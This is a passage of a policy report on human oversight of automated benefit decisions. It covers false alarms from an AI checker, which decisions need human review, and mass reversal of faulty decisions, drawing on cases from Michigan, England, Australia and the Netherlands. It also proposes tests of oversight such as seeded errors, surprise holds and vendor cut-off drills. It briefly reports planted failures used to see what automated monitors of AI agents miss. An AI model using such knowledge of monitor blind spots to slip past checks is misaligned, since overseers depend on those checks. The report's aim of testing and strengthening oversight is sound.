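False alarms limit how widely the agency can use the checker. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of the 49,000 correct decisions, it would produce 980 false flags a day on top of the 450 real ones. Reviewing all 1,430 properly would take almost the entire day's capacity. If the agency used the checker only on the 5,000 adverse decisions, and 2 percent of those were wrong, it would produce about 143 flags at the same error rates, 45 of them real.

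How the checker presents a flag also matters. Xu and colleagues showed people the AI model's two most likely answers, with brief explanations, on the questions where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, mainly because people adopted correct suggestions. When the AI was wrong, the improvement was not statistically significant. A flag that reads "this refusal is wrong" encourages reviewers to defer to it, just as the original recommendation did, whereas showing the payslip beside the mismatched database entry gives them evidence to check.

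### Which decisions need a person every time

The example agency has good reasons not to require a person to review every decision. Most of its decisions renew existing payments, and reading all of them would delay money for people whose claims nobody disputes. The agency would also need 32 times as many reviewers as it has now, and spending the money for their salaries on better software or faster appeals might help claimants more.

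Human review can also make results worse. *Putting a human in the loop*, by Sele and Chugunova, reports an experiment in which people were more willing to use an algorithm's recommendations if they could adjust them, but the adjustments reduced accuracy. They also followed algorithmic recommendations more closely than nearly identical human ones. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), the people monitoring the algorithm in that experiment were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations.

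*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that courts instead check whether an agency has properly audited its AI system. An agency can often reuse one evaluation for many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. A thorough test of the software that reads payslips, for example, would be relevant to every claim with a payslip until the vendor changed the software.

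Such a test can't tell the shop worker whether the software read her own payslip correctly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes a related point about people who only set a system's goals and review its overall performance. This approach works at any volume, but they discover harm to individuals late. Some decisions are too serious for that. At a benefits agency, a person should review at least these before they take effect:

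- accusations of fraud and penalties, which require a judgment about what someone knew or intended
- decisions to end or sharply cut a payment that someone already lives on
- adverse decisions that depend on judgment, such as whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment
- adverse decisions where an independent record contradicts the system, as when it counted two payslips and the upload service counted three
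- adverse decisions that the claimant has challenged, with a reviewer who had no part in the first decision

The shop worker's refusal isn't on this list. She made a new claim, the rule was a simple income limit, and the system counted all her payslips but misread one figure. Before the letter goes out, the AI checker might catch the error, or a human reviewer might if her case is sampled. The agency could guarantee her a human review only by reviewing all 5,000 adverse decisions a day, which would take 129 reviewers instead of 40. A legislature could reasonably decide that a refusal of housing benefit is serious enough to justify paying for the extra reviewers.

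### Dividing the 1,560 reviews

With 40 reviewers, the example agency might divide a day's work like this:

| Cases | Reviews a day | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that always need a person | 500 | The law |
| Random sample of all decisions | 150 | Overseeing body |
| 30 from each of 15 categories, mostly adverse | 450 | Overseeing body |
| Adverse decisions flagged by the AI checker | 150 | Checker run by the overseeing body |
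| Other risk signals, including low confidence | 210 | Agency's internal unit |
| Cases that reviewers pick themselves | 100 | Reviewers |

If 2 percent of decisions are wrong, each day's random sample has a 95 percent chance of including at least one error, and a week's samples are enough to estimate the error rate to within a percentage point. Reviewers should judge the random and category cases before seeing the system's answer. They can't do this for cases the AI checker flags, because a flag already suggests that the system was wrong.

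The figure of 500 mandatory reviews is a guess. If there were 900, managers would be tempted to review 400 fewer sampled cases, since nobody outside the agency is waiting for those. The agency should instead delay some of the mandatory decisions, continue existing payments in the meantime, and ask for more reviewers. Without the samples, it would have no reliable way to tell whether the decisions nobody reads are getting worse.

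## Reversing decisions that have already taken effect

If daily samples show that the example agency has wrongly refused people for six weeks, a hold stops further refusals but does nothing for people who already have their refusal letters. Some of them will have missed an appeal deadline or borrowed money for the rent. In *The Reversal Gap*, Zinner (2026) uses the title phrase for the time when a system is off but its decisions still affect people. That gap lasted years in Michigan and four days in England.

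### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using software called MiDAS to decide who had committed benefit fraud. The Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), a federal appeals ruling, describes how the software worked. The court took the claimants' allegations as true because the case hadn't gone to trial.

MiDAS spread a person's quarterly earnings evenly across its weeks, much as Robodebt did with yearly income, so someone who worked in one week of a quarter and truthfully reported no income in another seemed to have lied. MiDAS then sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the person's online account, which many former claimants no longer checked. If the person didn't reply within ten days, or chose certain answers, the software classified the case as intentional fraud. It demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of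 four times that amount.

No human took part in these findings for 22 months. Staff then warned the agency's director that the system was finding fraud too often, and she ordered them to turn off the automatic findings in August 2015, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*.

The existing findings stayed in force. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but the plaintiffs alleged in their complaint that most learned of the finding after the deadline. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, said she learned of her 2014 finding in December 2015, four months after the switch-off, when the agency refused her new claim. MiDAS also mailed monthly demands and automatically started tax refund seizures. The head of the collection unit testified that she had no power to stop collection. Her staff told callers who wanted to dispute a finding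 to hang up and call another number.

A second appeals ruling in 2023, FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, softens this account. The court found that the agency had sent the four remaining plaintiffs questionnaires and notices explaining how to appeal before it took anything from them. None of the four lost a benefit they were receiving at the time. They lost money months or years later, when the agency refused new claims, seized tax refunds or garnished wages (collected the debt directly from their pay). The agency therefore had months in which it could have cancelled the finding before these four people lost any money. The court ruled that two supervisors weren't personally liable.

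Staff had to reread the cases one at a time. The Associated Press (2017) reported that they overturned 20,965 of the 22,427 findings in the first large group, or 93 percent. The 2019 ruling attributes this figure to Michigan's Auditor General, but the Associated Press describes a state review that a member of Congress had requested.

The review ended in August 2017, two years after the software was switched off. Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the totals for 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The unemployment agency reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the software had made alone, and 44 percent of the 22,589 that an investigator had also handled. It was refunding $20.8 million.

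Missing evidence slowed the work. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), wage averaging accounted for 72 percent of that year's reversals. Only a weekly breakdown from the employer could show whether the person had worked in the disputed weeks. Employers often didn't provide one, so the agency reversed these findings unless it received the breakdown. It could have applied the same rule to every averaged case in August 2015, provided it could list them.

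Compensation took much longer. Bridge Michigan reports that a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement in January 2024, after nearly nine years of litigation, and that about 3,200 people will share it. The agency says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023). The settlement covers only people who had to pay, or lost a tax refund, without a chance to be heard. A 2019 state supreme court decision had further reduced the number who qualified, according to the State of Michigan's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022).

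### England's A-level grades

English universities select students largely by their results in A-levels, the exams that most take at 18. When the pandemic forced the government to cancel the 2020 exams, the regulator Ofqual asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would most likely have earned and to rank the students in each subject. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) describes how a statistical model then predicted each school's spread of grades from its past results, adjusted for how well its current students had done in earlier exams. The exam boards moved students' grades up or down to fit the prediction.

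Students received these calculated grades on August 13. The model had lowered 39.1 percent of 718,276 grades, or about 281,000, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020). About two thirds of A-level students had at least one lowered grade.

On August 17 the authorities decided to give every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated grade, without requiring students to apply or prove anything. The exam boards had held the teachers' grades since June, so correcting the results took little more than comparing two columns of data. Individual appeals couldn't have corrected the grades in time, and Zinner quotes the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, conceding this.

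Ofqual had found before results day that the teachers' grades were generally optimistic, which is partly why it used a model. The grades still made a quick reversal possible because schools had supplied them before the model ran and the government was willing to accept their flaws.

England also had an easier problem than Michigan. Its grades had been in use for four days, while some of Michigan's findings were nearly two years old and had already led to other decisions. Some students may have lost a university place even in those four days, but Ofqual counted only grades in its analysis.

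### Compensation in Australia and the Netherlands

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that repairing a debt's consequences takes much longer than cancelling the debt. The department stopped averaging incomes in late 2019 and later refunded debts or reduced them to zero. iTnews' *Gov offers another $475m compensation for Robodebt victims* values the first settlement at A$1.8 billion. Only about A$112 million was compensation, which the government distributed through the class action in 2022, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*.

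According to the broadcaster SBS, the first settlement didn't account for information that the Royal Commission later uncovered. The claimants' lawyers appealed in 2024, and in June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million. About 125,000 people had registered for a share.

They could choose between a fixed payment and an individual assessment. The lawyers running the scheme expect to make the fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, and to start paying the individually assessed amounts in mid-2028, more than eight years after the department stopped averaging. Administration may cost up to A$60 million, or A$480 per registered person.

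The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) told people to register by March 6, 2026 or lose their entitlement, though the scheme accepted late registrations until May 15. The government already knew who was eligible, since it sent them the notices. The compensation could also have caused new losses, because the tax and benefit rules might have treated it as income. In the Australian Government's *Robodebt compensation payments to be exempt from tax*, ministers promised legislation to prevent this.

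The Dutch government is still compensating parents from whom the tax authority wrongly reclaimed childcare benefits. Staff had completed nearly all full assessments of parents' cases by the end of 2025, according to the official progress report republished by 1848.nl, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026 (23e VGR)* (2026). Claims for additional damage were still under way.

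*Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (Dagblad010, 2026) compares two ways parents can make these claims. They can list their losses on a government website and receive an offer in as little as a month. Or they can tell their story to a foundation, SGH, which works out the amount and takes about three times as long. Four out of five choose the foundation. Parents wrongly accused by the state may not want to fill in another government form, so a fast route helps only if people trust it.

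SGH completes about 300 claims a month but would need to complete at least 675 for the government to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. At the current rate, it would finish about 4,500 of the roughly 10,000 claims needed in the 15 months from October 2026. The parliamentary question *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026) put the wait before SGH takes up a claim at 180 days. The rules are also still changing. In October 2026, the government sent parliament a bill to clarify the steps and deadlines for municipalities and parents, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026).

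### What carries over to AI

These systems were mostly simple automation. MiDAS, for instance, followed logic trees that the agency's staff designed. The cases therefore provide little evidence about how often a modern AI system makes mistakes. But missed deadlines, automatic collection and slow compensation would do the same damage if a language model had made the original decision.

AI does make it harder to find the affected people. Michigan's averaging was a written rule, so in principle the agency could search for every finding that used it. Misread payslips don't result from a written rule, so an agency can't search for them in the same way. To find people like the shop worker, the example agency would have to run corrected software on the stored payslips and list the cases in which the outcome changed. The corrected software would also make some mistakes, so reviewers should check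 samples from both the cases it lists and the cases it leaves out.

Drawing on a workshop of officials, companies and researchers, Landau, Dempsey and colleagues argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (2024) that a government system must be able to reproduce a past decision. Keeping the old version of the system may not be enough, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. The agency should therefore rely on its record of what the model received and produced, rather than on running the model again.

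### Preparing for reversal before anything goes wrong

England could reverse its grades because it had something to replace them with. A benefits agency can restore awards that the system wrongly cut if it keeps the old payment lists from its fallback procedure. This doesn't help the shop worker, because her claim was new and restoring her earlier position would leave her without housing benefit.

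For new claims, the agency can use the fallback procedure's provisional award, based on what the claimant declared. The shop worker would get a provisional award if she entered her true wage of 1,400 on the form. Some claimants will have declared too little, just as some teachers graded too generously. The agency should decide in advance how much of this error it will accept, because it won't have time to debate this after a failure.

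If the independent record shows which version of the model and rules produced each decision, the agency can list every refusal from a faulty release within hours. Otherwise, it has to open case files to find the affected decisions.

The oversight body must also be able to trace a decision's effects after the agency issues it. A fraud finding may prompt an employer to deduct money from wages, a tax office to seize a refund and another agency to flag the person as a risk. Michigan dropped criminal charges against 186 people in July 2017, nearly two years after it turned off its automatic fraud findings, according to WXYZ's *Michigan reverses 70 percent of fraud cases to refund $21M*.

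At the example agency, the release service could keep a list of everyone who received each decision and send them a cancellation under the same case number. Each recipient would have to confirm that it had removed the flag or stopped the deduction. Recipients may have passed the information on, so they need to keep lists too. Some effects, such as a loan from a relative, won't appear on any list, so the agency has to ask the claimant about them.

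*Batch reversal* means undoing a whole class of decisions at once instead of case by case. The agency's internal unit and the regulator should both have clear legal authority to order it, as they do for holds. If the agency objects, a court can hear the dispute while claimants receive provisional payments. The head of collections should have to stop collecting as soon as the unit or the regulator orders a reversal.

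The power to reverse decisions should work only in the claimant's favor. If the system has wrongly approved thousands of claims, withdrawing those approvals all at once would create thousands of new adverse decisions, and each person would need notice and a chance to reply first.

When a faulty system has made a decision, the agency should tell the person about the fault by post as well as online, and the time to appeal should start again from that notice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency agreed to send fraud findings by mail as well as email, and to delay collection while an appeal is pending (*Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases*, 2017). The delay protects people who appeal in time, but someone who has missed the deadline has no pending appeal, so collection can continue unless the deadline reopens.

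Finally, the agency should bear the burden of proof. It caused the error and holds most of the records, while a claimant may have thrown away a payslip from two years ago. Michigan adopted a version of this rule when it reversed findings based on averaged wages unless an employer supplied weekly wages. The law could go further and make a reversal final if the agency doesn't justify the original decision within a fixed time.

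### Two ways to repair 15,000 refusals

Suppose a fault affects 1 percent of the example agency's decisions, or 500 a day, and every affected decision is a refusal. If nobody notices for 30 working days, the fault will have affected 15,000 decisions.

A full repair takes two hours per case because the reviewer has to get the wage record, make a new decision, calculate arrears and correct any records that other bodies hold. The total is 30,000 hours. The 40 reviewers work a combined 260 hours a day, so they would need about 115 working days, or more than five months. They would do none of their usual work in that time and would miss about 180,000 reviews of new decisions.

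Suppose 12,000 of the 15,000 refusals were wrong, the other 3,000 applicants were ineligible on other grounds, and reviewers reach the wrong answer in 5 percent of cases. In the first route, each refusal stands until a reviewer reaches it. In the second, the agency reverses all 15,000 on the first day, starts provisional payments and then checks the cases in the same way.

| | Case by case | Batch reversal, then checks |
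|---|---|---|
| Eligible people unpaid after the first day | About 12,000 | 0 |
| Ineligible people receiving payments after the first day | Almost none | About 3,000 |
| Average wait for a check | 58 working days | 58 working days |
| Total time with the wrong outcome before a check | 692,000 person-days without benefit | 173,000 person-days of overpayment |
| Eligible people refused after the check | 600 | 600 |
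| Ineligible people paid after the check | 150 | 150 |

Case-by-case review and batch reversal end with the same 750 errors, because the same reviewers check the same cases. Until the reviews are finished, case-by-case review leaves some eligible people without money, while batch reversal overpays some ineligible people. The eligible people go without money for four times as many days as the ineligible people are overpaid.

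Batch reversal also makes the checks less urgent. The reviewers could first check 400 random cases, which would take about three days, to estimate the share of ineligible people to within four percentage points. If the share were tiny, the agency might leave the remaining cases until each person's next routine income check and return the reviewers to new decisions.

A time limit on the agency would also have a drawback. If reversals became final after 60 working days, the reviewers would have checked 7,800 cases by then, and about 1,440 ineligible people among the other 7,200 would keep their awards until the next income check.

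Whether batch reversal is the better route depends on what share of the original decisions were wrong. If a day without benefit counts as equally bad as a day of overpayment, batch reversal does less harm when more than half were wrong. If a day without benefit is five times as bad, the threshold falls to one in six. The legislature should decide how to weigh these two harms, since that is a value judgment.

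By this measure, Michigan should have cancelled all 40,195 findings that its software made alone. The state's own review suggests that doing so in 2015 would have cleared about 34,000 people up to two years sooner, assuming one finding per person. It would also have wrongly cancelled about 6,000 findings. Cases with an investigator had an error rate of 44 percent, so they would also meet the one-in-six test for cancellation.

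### The cost of reversing correct decisions

Those 6,000 findings may have included deliberate fraud, and clearing it risks being too lenient. The same Michigan agency later paid billions of dollars to fraudsters during the pandemic, according to Bridge Michigan.

An agency can lower this cost by cancelling only what the fault affected. The Talent Investment Agency reports that in most of Michigan's reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. The fraud label and the fourfold penalty were wrong, but some of the underlying debt was valid. Michigan could have removed the label and the penalty for everyone at once, paused collection, and had staff settle the debts individually.

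England's reversal was much broader. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, compared with about 2.4 points under the model. This made it harder for universities and employers to compare students from different years.

The benefit was also uneven. The share of results at grade A and above rose by 17.1 percentage points in independent schools and 11.6 in further education colleges, which mostly teach vocational courses. At grade C and above, the colleges had the larger rise, 16.3 points compared with 8.6 in independent schools. Ofqual attributes part of this to where each group's students usually fall on the grade scale, since independent schools already have many students near the top.

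About 16,000 calculated grades were higher than the teacher's, so simply returning to the teachers' grades would have lowered grades that students had already received. Letting everyone keep the higher grade avoided this. Likewise, the rule that bars a benefits agency from recovering overpayments caused by an outage should also cover money paid under a batch reversal, unless the claimant lied.

### What nobody can undo

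Correcting a decision and issuing back payment cannot undo some harms, such as an eviction. Cahoo alleged that she was evicted after the fraud finding, and another plaintiff, Kristen Mendyk, alleged that it drove her into bankruptcy. Neither claim was proved at trial.

In the Netherlands, the authorities placed some children of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal in care. 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), a government letter from September, reports on measures for these young people and describes how government interventions piled up, starting with the wrongful demands for repayment. In November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one affected parent's children, according to *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a parliamentary question by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026). The judgment may bring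 the children money, but it cannot restore the years the family spent apart. Similarly, a deported person who wins an appeal from abroad may already have lost a job and a home, or come to harm.

Because reversal can't repair such harm, the agency should delay carrying out any decision likely to cause it until a human reviewer has checked the original documents and the time to appeal has passed. If the affected person appeals, the delay should last until a tribunal has ruled. For deportations, a tribunal should also be able to hear the appeal while the person is still in the country.

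Delay costs money, so it can't apply to every decision. Suppose the example agency ends 200 awards a day, each worth 600 a month, and 2 percent of these decisions are wrong. If it delayed them by a month, then for each day's decisions it would pay 117,600 to 196 people who weren't entitled to it to give four wrongly treated people time to object, or 29,400 for each of the four. The money would go to people who are probably not rich, so it is less wasteful than it looks, but the agency would still struggle to defend spending it when the change in an award is small. The case for waiting is much stronger if losing the award would probably lead to eviction, or if the model is new and nobody knows its error rate.

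A delay before a decision takes effect helps only if the agency uses the time. In Michigan, the agency took the four plaintiffs' money even though months or years had passed since the finding. A useful delay includes an attempt to reach the person by post and phone, an explanation of which wage or document caused the decision, and access to a staff member who can cancel it.

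## Testing whether the oversight works

The tests below make something go wrong on purpose and measure what happens. Whoever approves the example agency's oversight needs them because a statute, a release service, an independent record and a plan for reversals don't prove that anyone would catch a wrong refusal. A year without reported errors doesn't prove it either.

| Test | Who runs it | Pass mark | What failure looks like |
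|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors among real cases | Regulator | Reviewers catch 80 of 100, and at least half of each kind | Reviewers approve a refusal that the payslip contradicts |
| Hold without warning | Audit office, through the regulator's duty officer | No affected letter leaves more than an hour after the order | The console shows a hold while the printer keeps running |
| Loss of the login system, then of the vendor | Regulator | Inspector gets in within 30 minutes, a hold works, the bank accepts the day's payment file | Somebody has to phone the vendor |
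| Rebuilding 50 refusals | Inspector with no access to the case system | All 50 | The record contains a wage but no payslip |
| Trial batch reversal on copied data | Agency staff, with the regulator marking | Staff list 190 of 200 affected cases within a working day | Staff can list the refusals but not what followed from them |
| Challenge by test claimants | Ombudsman | 18 of 20 get the error corrected within ten working days | The letter gives no figure to dispute |

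The pass marks are judgments, because research can't yet show that 80 is enough and 70 is too few. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks and proxy measures. The regulator should still set the marks before the test, because a bad result is easy to excuse afterward. A new system can go through most of the tests before launch, using dummy letters and payments. The seeded-error test needs reviewers working through a real queue, so it should be run in a pilot.

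### Planting errors

A *seeded error* is a known wrong case placed among real ones to test whether reviewers catch it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a precedent in medical testing, where laboratories face sanctions unless they process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples. It also reports that Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, planted failures in records of AI agents' work to see what two companies' automated monitors missed.

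At the example agency, the regulator could build a seeded error like this:

1. Two officials separately work out the right answer to a closed case from the original documents.
2. They keep an untouched copy of the file.
3. They change one thing. In a case like the shop worker's, the payslips still show 1,400 but the database now shows 1,900, and the system's recommendation becomes a refusal.
4. They give the case a new name and date and put it in the review queue.
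5. The release service blocks the letter, whatever the reviewer decides.
6. The regulator notes the reviewer's decision and the reason for it. Rejecting the case for an unrelated reason doesn't count as a catch.

The first three steps follow *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for checking AI judgment in science. It also compares results under neutral instructions with results under an explicit audit. An agency can do the same by warning half its reviewers that errors are present. If the warned half catch 80 percent of the errors and the others catch 40 percent, reviewers can find the errors but usually don't look. If both halves catch 40 percent, more vigilance won't help, and the reviewers need more time or better evidence.

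Suppose reviewers catch 40 of 100 seeded errors, and the agency's random sample shows an error rate of 1 percent. If they miss real errors as often as seeded ones, the true rate is:

1% ÷ 0.40 = 2.5%

That means 1,250 wrong decisions a day instead of 500. With only 100 seeded cases, the catch rate could plausibly be between 31 and 50 percent, which puts the true error rate between 2.0 and 3.2 percent. The 1 percent figure also has sampling error.

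False alarms can make the error rate look too high. If reviewers also wrongly reject one correct decision in 200, half of the reported 1 percent is false alarms, and the true rate, once missed errors are included, is only about 1.3 percent. A second person should check each reported error against the original documents before it is counted. In a weekly sample of 750, that means checking seven or eight cases.

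The calculation also assumes that the seeded errors resemble the real ones. The next table divides the same 40 catches by kind of error and estimates the true rate for each kind.

| Kind of error | Seeded | Caught | Reported rate | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread figure | 50 | 30 | 0.75% | 1.25% |
| Misapplied benefit rule | 30 | 9 | 0.15% | 0.50% |
| Document missing from the file | 20 | 1 | 0.10% | 2.00% |
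| Total | 100 | 40 | 1.00% | 3.75% |

The estimate rises from 2.5 to 3.75 percent because reviewers almost never notice a missing document, so they probably miss many for each one they report. But the 2 percent in that row is based on reviewers catching only one seeded case. If they had caught two, it would be 1 percent. The regulator should seed more cases of that kind before relying on the total.

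A catch rate of 40 percent applies only to the cases that reach a reviewer. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), an exploratory study of AI assurance in public services, points out that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. If the example agency chose its 1,560 daily reviews at random, reviewers would catch about 16 of the 1,250 daily errors. Testers should therefore insert some seeded errors before the sampling and the AI checker, so that the test covers the whole oversight process.

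### Override rates and other routine figures

An override rate of zero can mean that the reviewer is inattentive or that the system is right. Suppose two reviewers each read 750 randomly chosen decisions and override none. One caught 18 of 20 errors planted as a test, and the other caught one. Finding nothing in 750 cases suggests that errors the reviewer would notice make up less than about 0.4 percent of decisions. Dividing that figure by each reviewer's catch rate gives an upper limit for all errors of roughly 0.4 percent in the first reviewer's cases and 8 percent in the second's.

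*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that build and test software, treats operators as not reviewing if they never override a machine whose measured error rate is above zero. That test is too strict when an operator has reviewed few decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is wrong, a perfect reviewer who reads 200 has an 82 percent chance of finding nothing to override.

High override rates are also ambiguous, since they can come from a bad system or from reviewers who distrust a good one. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (May 2026) lists override frequency as one possible performance indicator. An agency can usefully track it but shouldn't set a target for it, because reviewers could meet the target by rejecting correct decisions.

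Some figures can reveal a problem with oversight but can't show that it works. A median review time of 40 seconds shows that most reviewers aren't comparing three payslips with the database, and a jump in complaints deserves an investigation. But reviewers can spend ten minutes on a case without making that comparison, and a low number of complaints is only weak evidence that the oversight works. The number of trained staff, the number of logins and the share of decisions with a human approval are worse guides, because all three can rise while nobody reads the files.

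*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) suggests more useful measures, including the quality of overrides, reports of near misses, and whether reviewers could change outcomes. The example agency could check whether reviewers changed outcomes by taking 50 overrides and asking the mail service which letters went out. Approvals also need checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with the system as well as for disagreeing, and auditing a sample of agreements for rubber-stamping.

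### Ordering a hold and cutting off the vendor

For the timed hold, the audit office picks an hour at random, including nights and weekends, and tells the regulator's duty officer to hold one narrow class of refusals. Nobody warns the agency or the vendor. The release service also withholds the usual instruction to the AI system to stop recommending those refusals, so the test shows whether the hold works even if the system keeps recommending them. The audit office finds out from the mail service when the last refusal letter went out. About 208 of the example agency's adverse decisions take effect every hour if they are spread evenly, so a hold that doesn't start until morning would miss many of them.

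A manager at the agency should then try to lift the hold alone, and the attempt should fail. An ordinary reviewer should start some of the tests. The EDPS checklist includes "stop-the-line" authority, meaning that operators can halt the whole system over a suspected fault without risking reprisals. A test started by the regulator wouldn't reveal whether junior staff are afraid to use that authority.

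Losing the login system and losing the vendor need separate drills. In the first, an administrator disables the inspectors' ordinary logins, and an inspector must use the emergency key to reach the records. In the second, the agency blocks the vendor's connections and keeps the vendor's engineers away for a day. The regulator orders a hold, and the fallback team prepares the day's payment file from the stored list. The bank checks that file but pays from the ordinary one, so a mistake in the drill doesn't leave anyone without rent money.

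Meanwhile, 20 staff make provisional awards from copies of old applications. At six minutes per application, they should finish 1,300 in a day. If they finish only 650, a real suspension would need about 308 people instead of 154. These drills also tend to expose ordinary problems, such as a safe whose combination nobody remembers.

### Rebuilding and reversing decisions

The inspector who rebuilds decisions draws 50 refusals from the mail service's list. The sample should include only adverse decisions, because the overseeing body holds full files only for those. Using only the independent record, the inspector finds the claimant's documents, the rule and model version in force, what the system left out and what the caseworker did, then applies the rule by hand. A refusal fails this test, even if it was correct, when the inspector has to call the agency to find out what a code means. A wrong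 refusal can pass if the record shows how it went wrong.

The pass mark is 50 out of 50 because the sample is small. Even a perfect score gives 95 percent confidence only that the inspector could rebuild at least 94 percent of all refusals. With two failures, that figure drops to about 88 percent. It's also worth having a colleague alter one wage and delete one entry in a copy of the log to test whether the inspector's hash check finds both changes.

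For the trial reversal, the regulator copies 20,000 past decisions to a computer with no connection to the bank or the printer. It plants an invented fault in 200 of them, such as a rule that treats weekly pay as monthly, and describes the fault to the agency as a claimant's lawyer might. Agency staff then have to list the affected cases, calculate the arrears and draft a cancellation to every employer, tax office or other body that received the decision. Finding 190 of the 200 isn't enough if the list also contains 5,000 unaffected people, so the regulator should also limit how many unaffected people the list can include, perhaps to 20. Because the copy contains real people's finances, it needs the same protection as the original, and the regulator should delete it after marking the exercise.

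### What published guides leave untested

Several of these tests have precedents in official guidance. The EDPS checklist includes planting anomalies and recording how accurately and quickly operators respond, third-party audits, and periodically making decisions without the system. It is a self-assessment for EU institutions and expressly not a formal compliance tool. It has no item on who controls the logs, the logins or the vendor's services, so an institution could satisfy every item even if the overseen system wrote the logs that the auditors sampled.

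The checklist gives 10 percent as an example sampling rate for those logs, but the number of cases is a better standard than the percentage. At the example agency, 10 percent would be 5,000 decisions a day, more than three times what its reviewers can properly read. At an office that made 200 decisions a day, it would be 20, and if 2 percent of decisions were wrong, that sample would have a one in three chance of including an error.

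*Meaningful Human Intervention*, a consultation document published by the Dutch data protection regulator (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) in March 2025, recommends recurring "mystery shopping", in which an organization deliberately gives reviewers misleading data or outputs. It treats the override rate only as a starting point for investigation. One of its questions is whether reviewers have more information than the algorithm, which bears directly on informational independence. But the organization that uses the algorithm would run the tests and judge the results.

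Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) summarizes responses to the Dutch regulator's consultation on meaningful human intervention. Some respondents wanted organizations to allow for external supervision, for example by keeping records that show how a decision came about. They also asked whether organizations can set requirements for outside developers or must accept the developers' choices. The regulator issued its final guidance in July 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) lists override rates among the metrics the guidance recommends for monitoring.

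*Keeping an Eye on AI*, the source of this report's definition of human oversight, comes closest to examining technical independence. In it, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into a real-time layer for individual outputs, a systemic layer for patterns and redesign, and a compliance layer for legal duties. Their template for documenting each layer has entries for technological dependencies and for how the oversight tools can fail. They tried the template on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave the job to the other.

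A completed template is only a description, so an agency could write "vendor console" under dependencies and do nothing about it. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that compliance criteria are hard to turn into tests. The template is still useful for deciding which connections to cut in the outage drill.

Crick proposes three tests of human involvement: controllability, authority and contestability. Crick argues that without all three, a human in the loop can mask a decision that people have in practice delegated to the machine. The timed hold tests controllability, and a stop ordered by a junior reviewer tests authority. Neither shows whether the reviewer has any facts from outside the overseen system, so informational independence needs a separate check, such as the seeded cases with a missing document.

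Contestability, in Crick's account, requires that the claimant have notice, reasons, a way to challenge the decision, and redress. To test it, the ombudsman gives 20 volunteers refusal letters based on invented claims with a planted error. Each volunteer has to find out from the letter which wage the agency used, dispute it, and get a correction from someone who took no part in the first decision. The volunteers should include people who don't use the internet, since an online form may be useless to them.

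### Cost and frequency

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to resource-intensive evaluations of whether oversight works. The tests in this section are nearer the resource-intensive end. The figures below are guesses for the example agency and assume an hour to build each seeded case, an hour to rebuild each refusal, and 20 minutes to recheck a decision that a reviewer has approved.

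| Test | How often | Staff days a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seeded errors | Quarterly | 72 |
| Timed hold | Quarterly | 8 |
| Login and vendor drills | Yearly | 25 |
| Rebuilding 50 refusals | Yearly | 8 |
| Trial batch reversal | Yearly | 10 |
| Test claimants | Yearly | 6 |
| Second look at 750 approved decisions | Yearly | 38 |

The total is 167 days, or 1.7 percent of the 10,000 days that 40 reviewers work in a year. A small agency would spend a larger share of its reviewers' time, because rebuilding 50 refusals takes as long there as anywhere else. It could share a testing team with other agencies.

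A major change to the system should trigger new tests before the next scheduled date. The EDPS checklist calls for reviewing the oversight protocol whenever the system is updated, because a change in its logic can make reviewers' training obsolete. If the vendor replaces the model, the regulator should repeat the seeded errors and the rebuilding test.

### Publishing results and preventing rehearsed performances

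The regulator itself should publish the results, including failures, with the estimated true error rate beside the reported one. It should keep the seeded cases and the timing of the next hold secret. It should not publish individual reviewers' scores, because four hundred seeded errors a year is only ten per reviewer, too few to judge anyone fairly. It can, however, send more seeded errors to a reviewer whose override rate looks odd.

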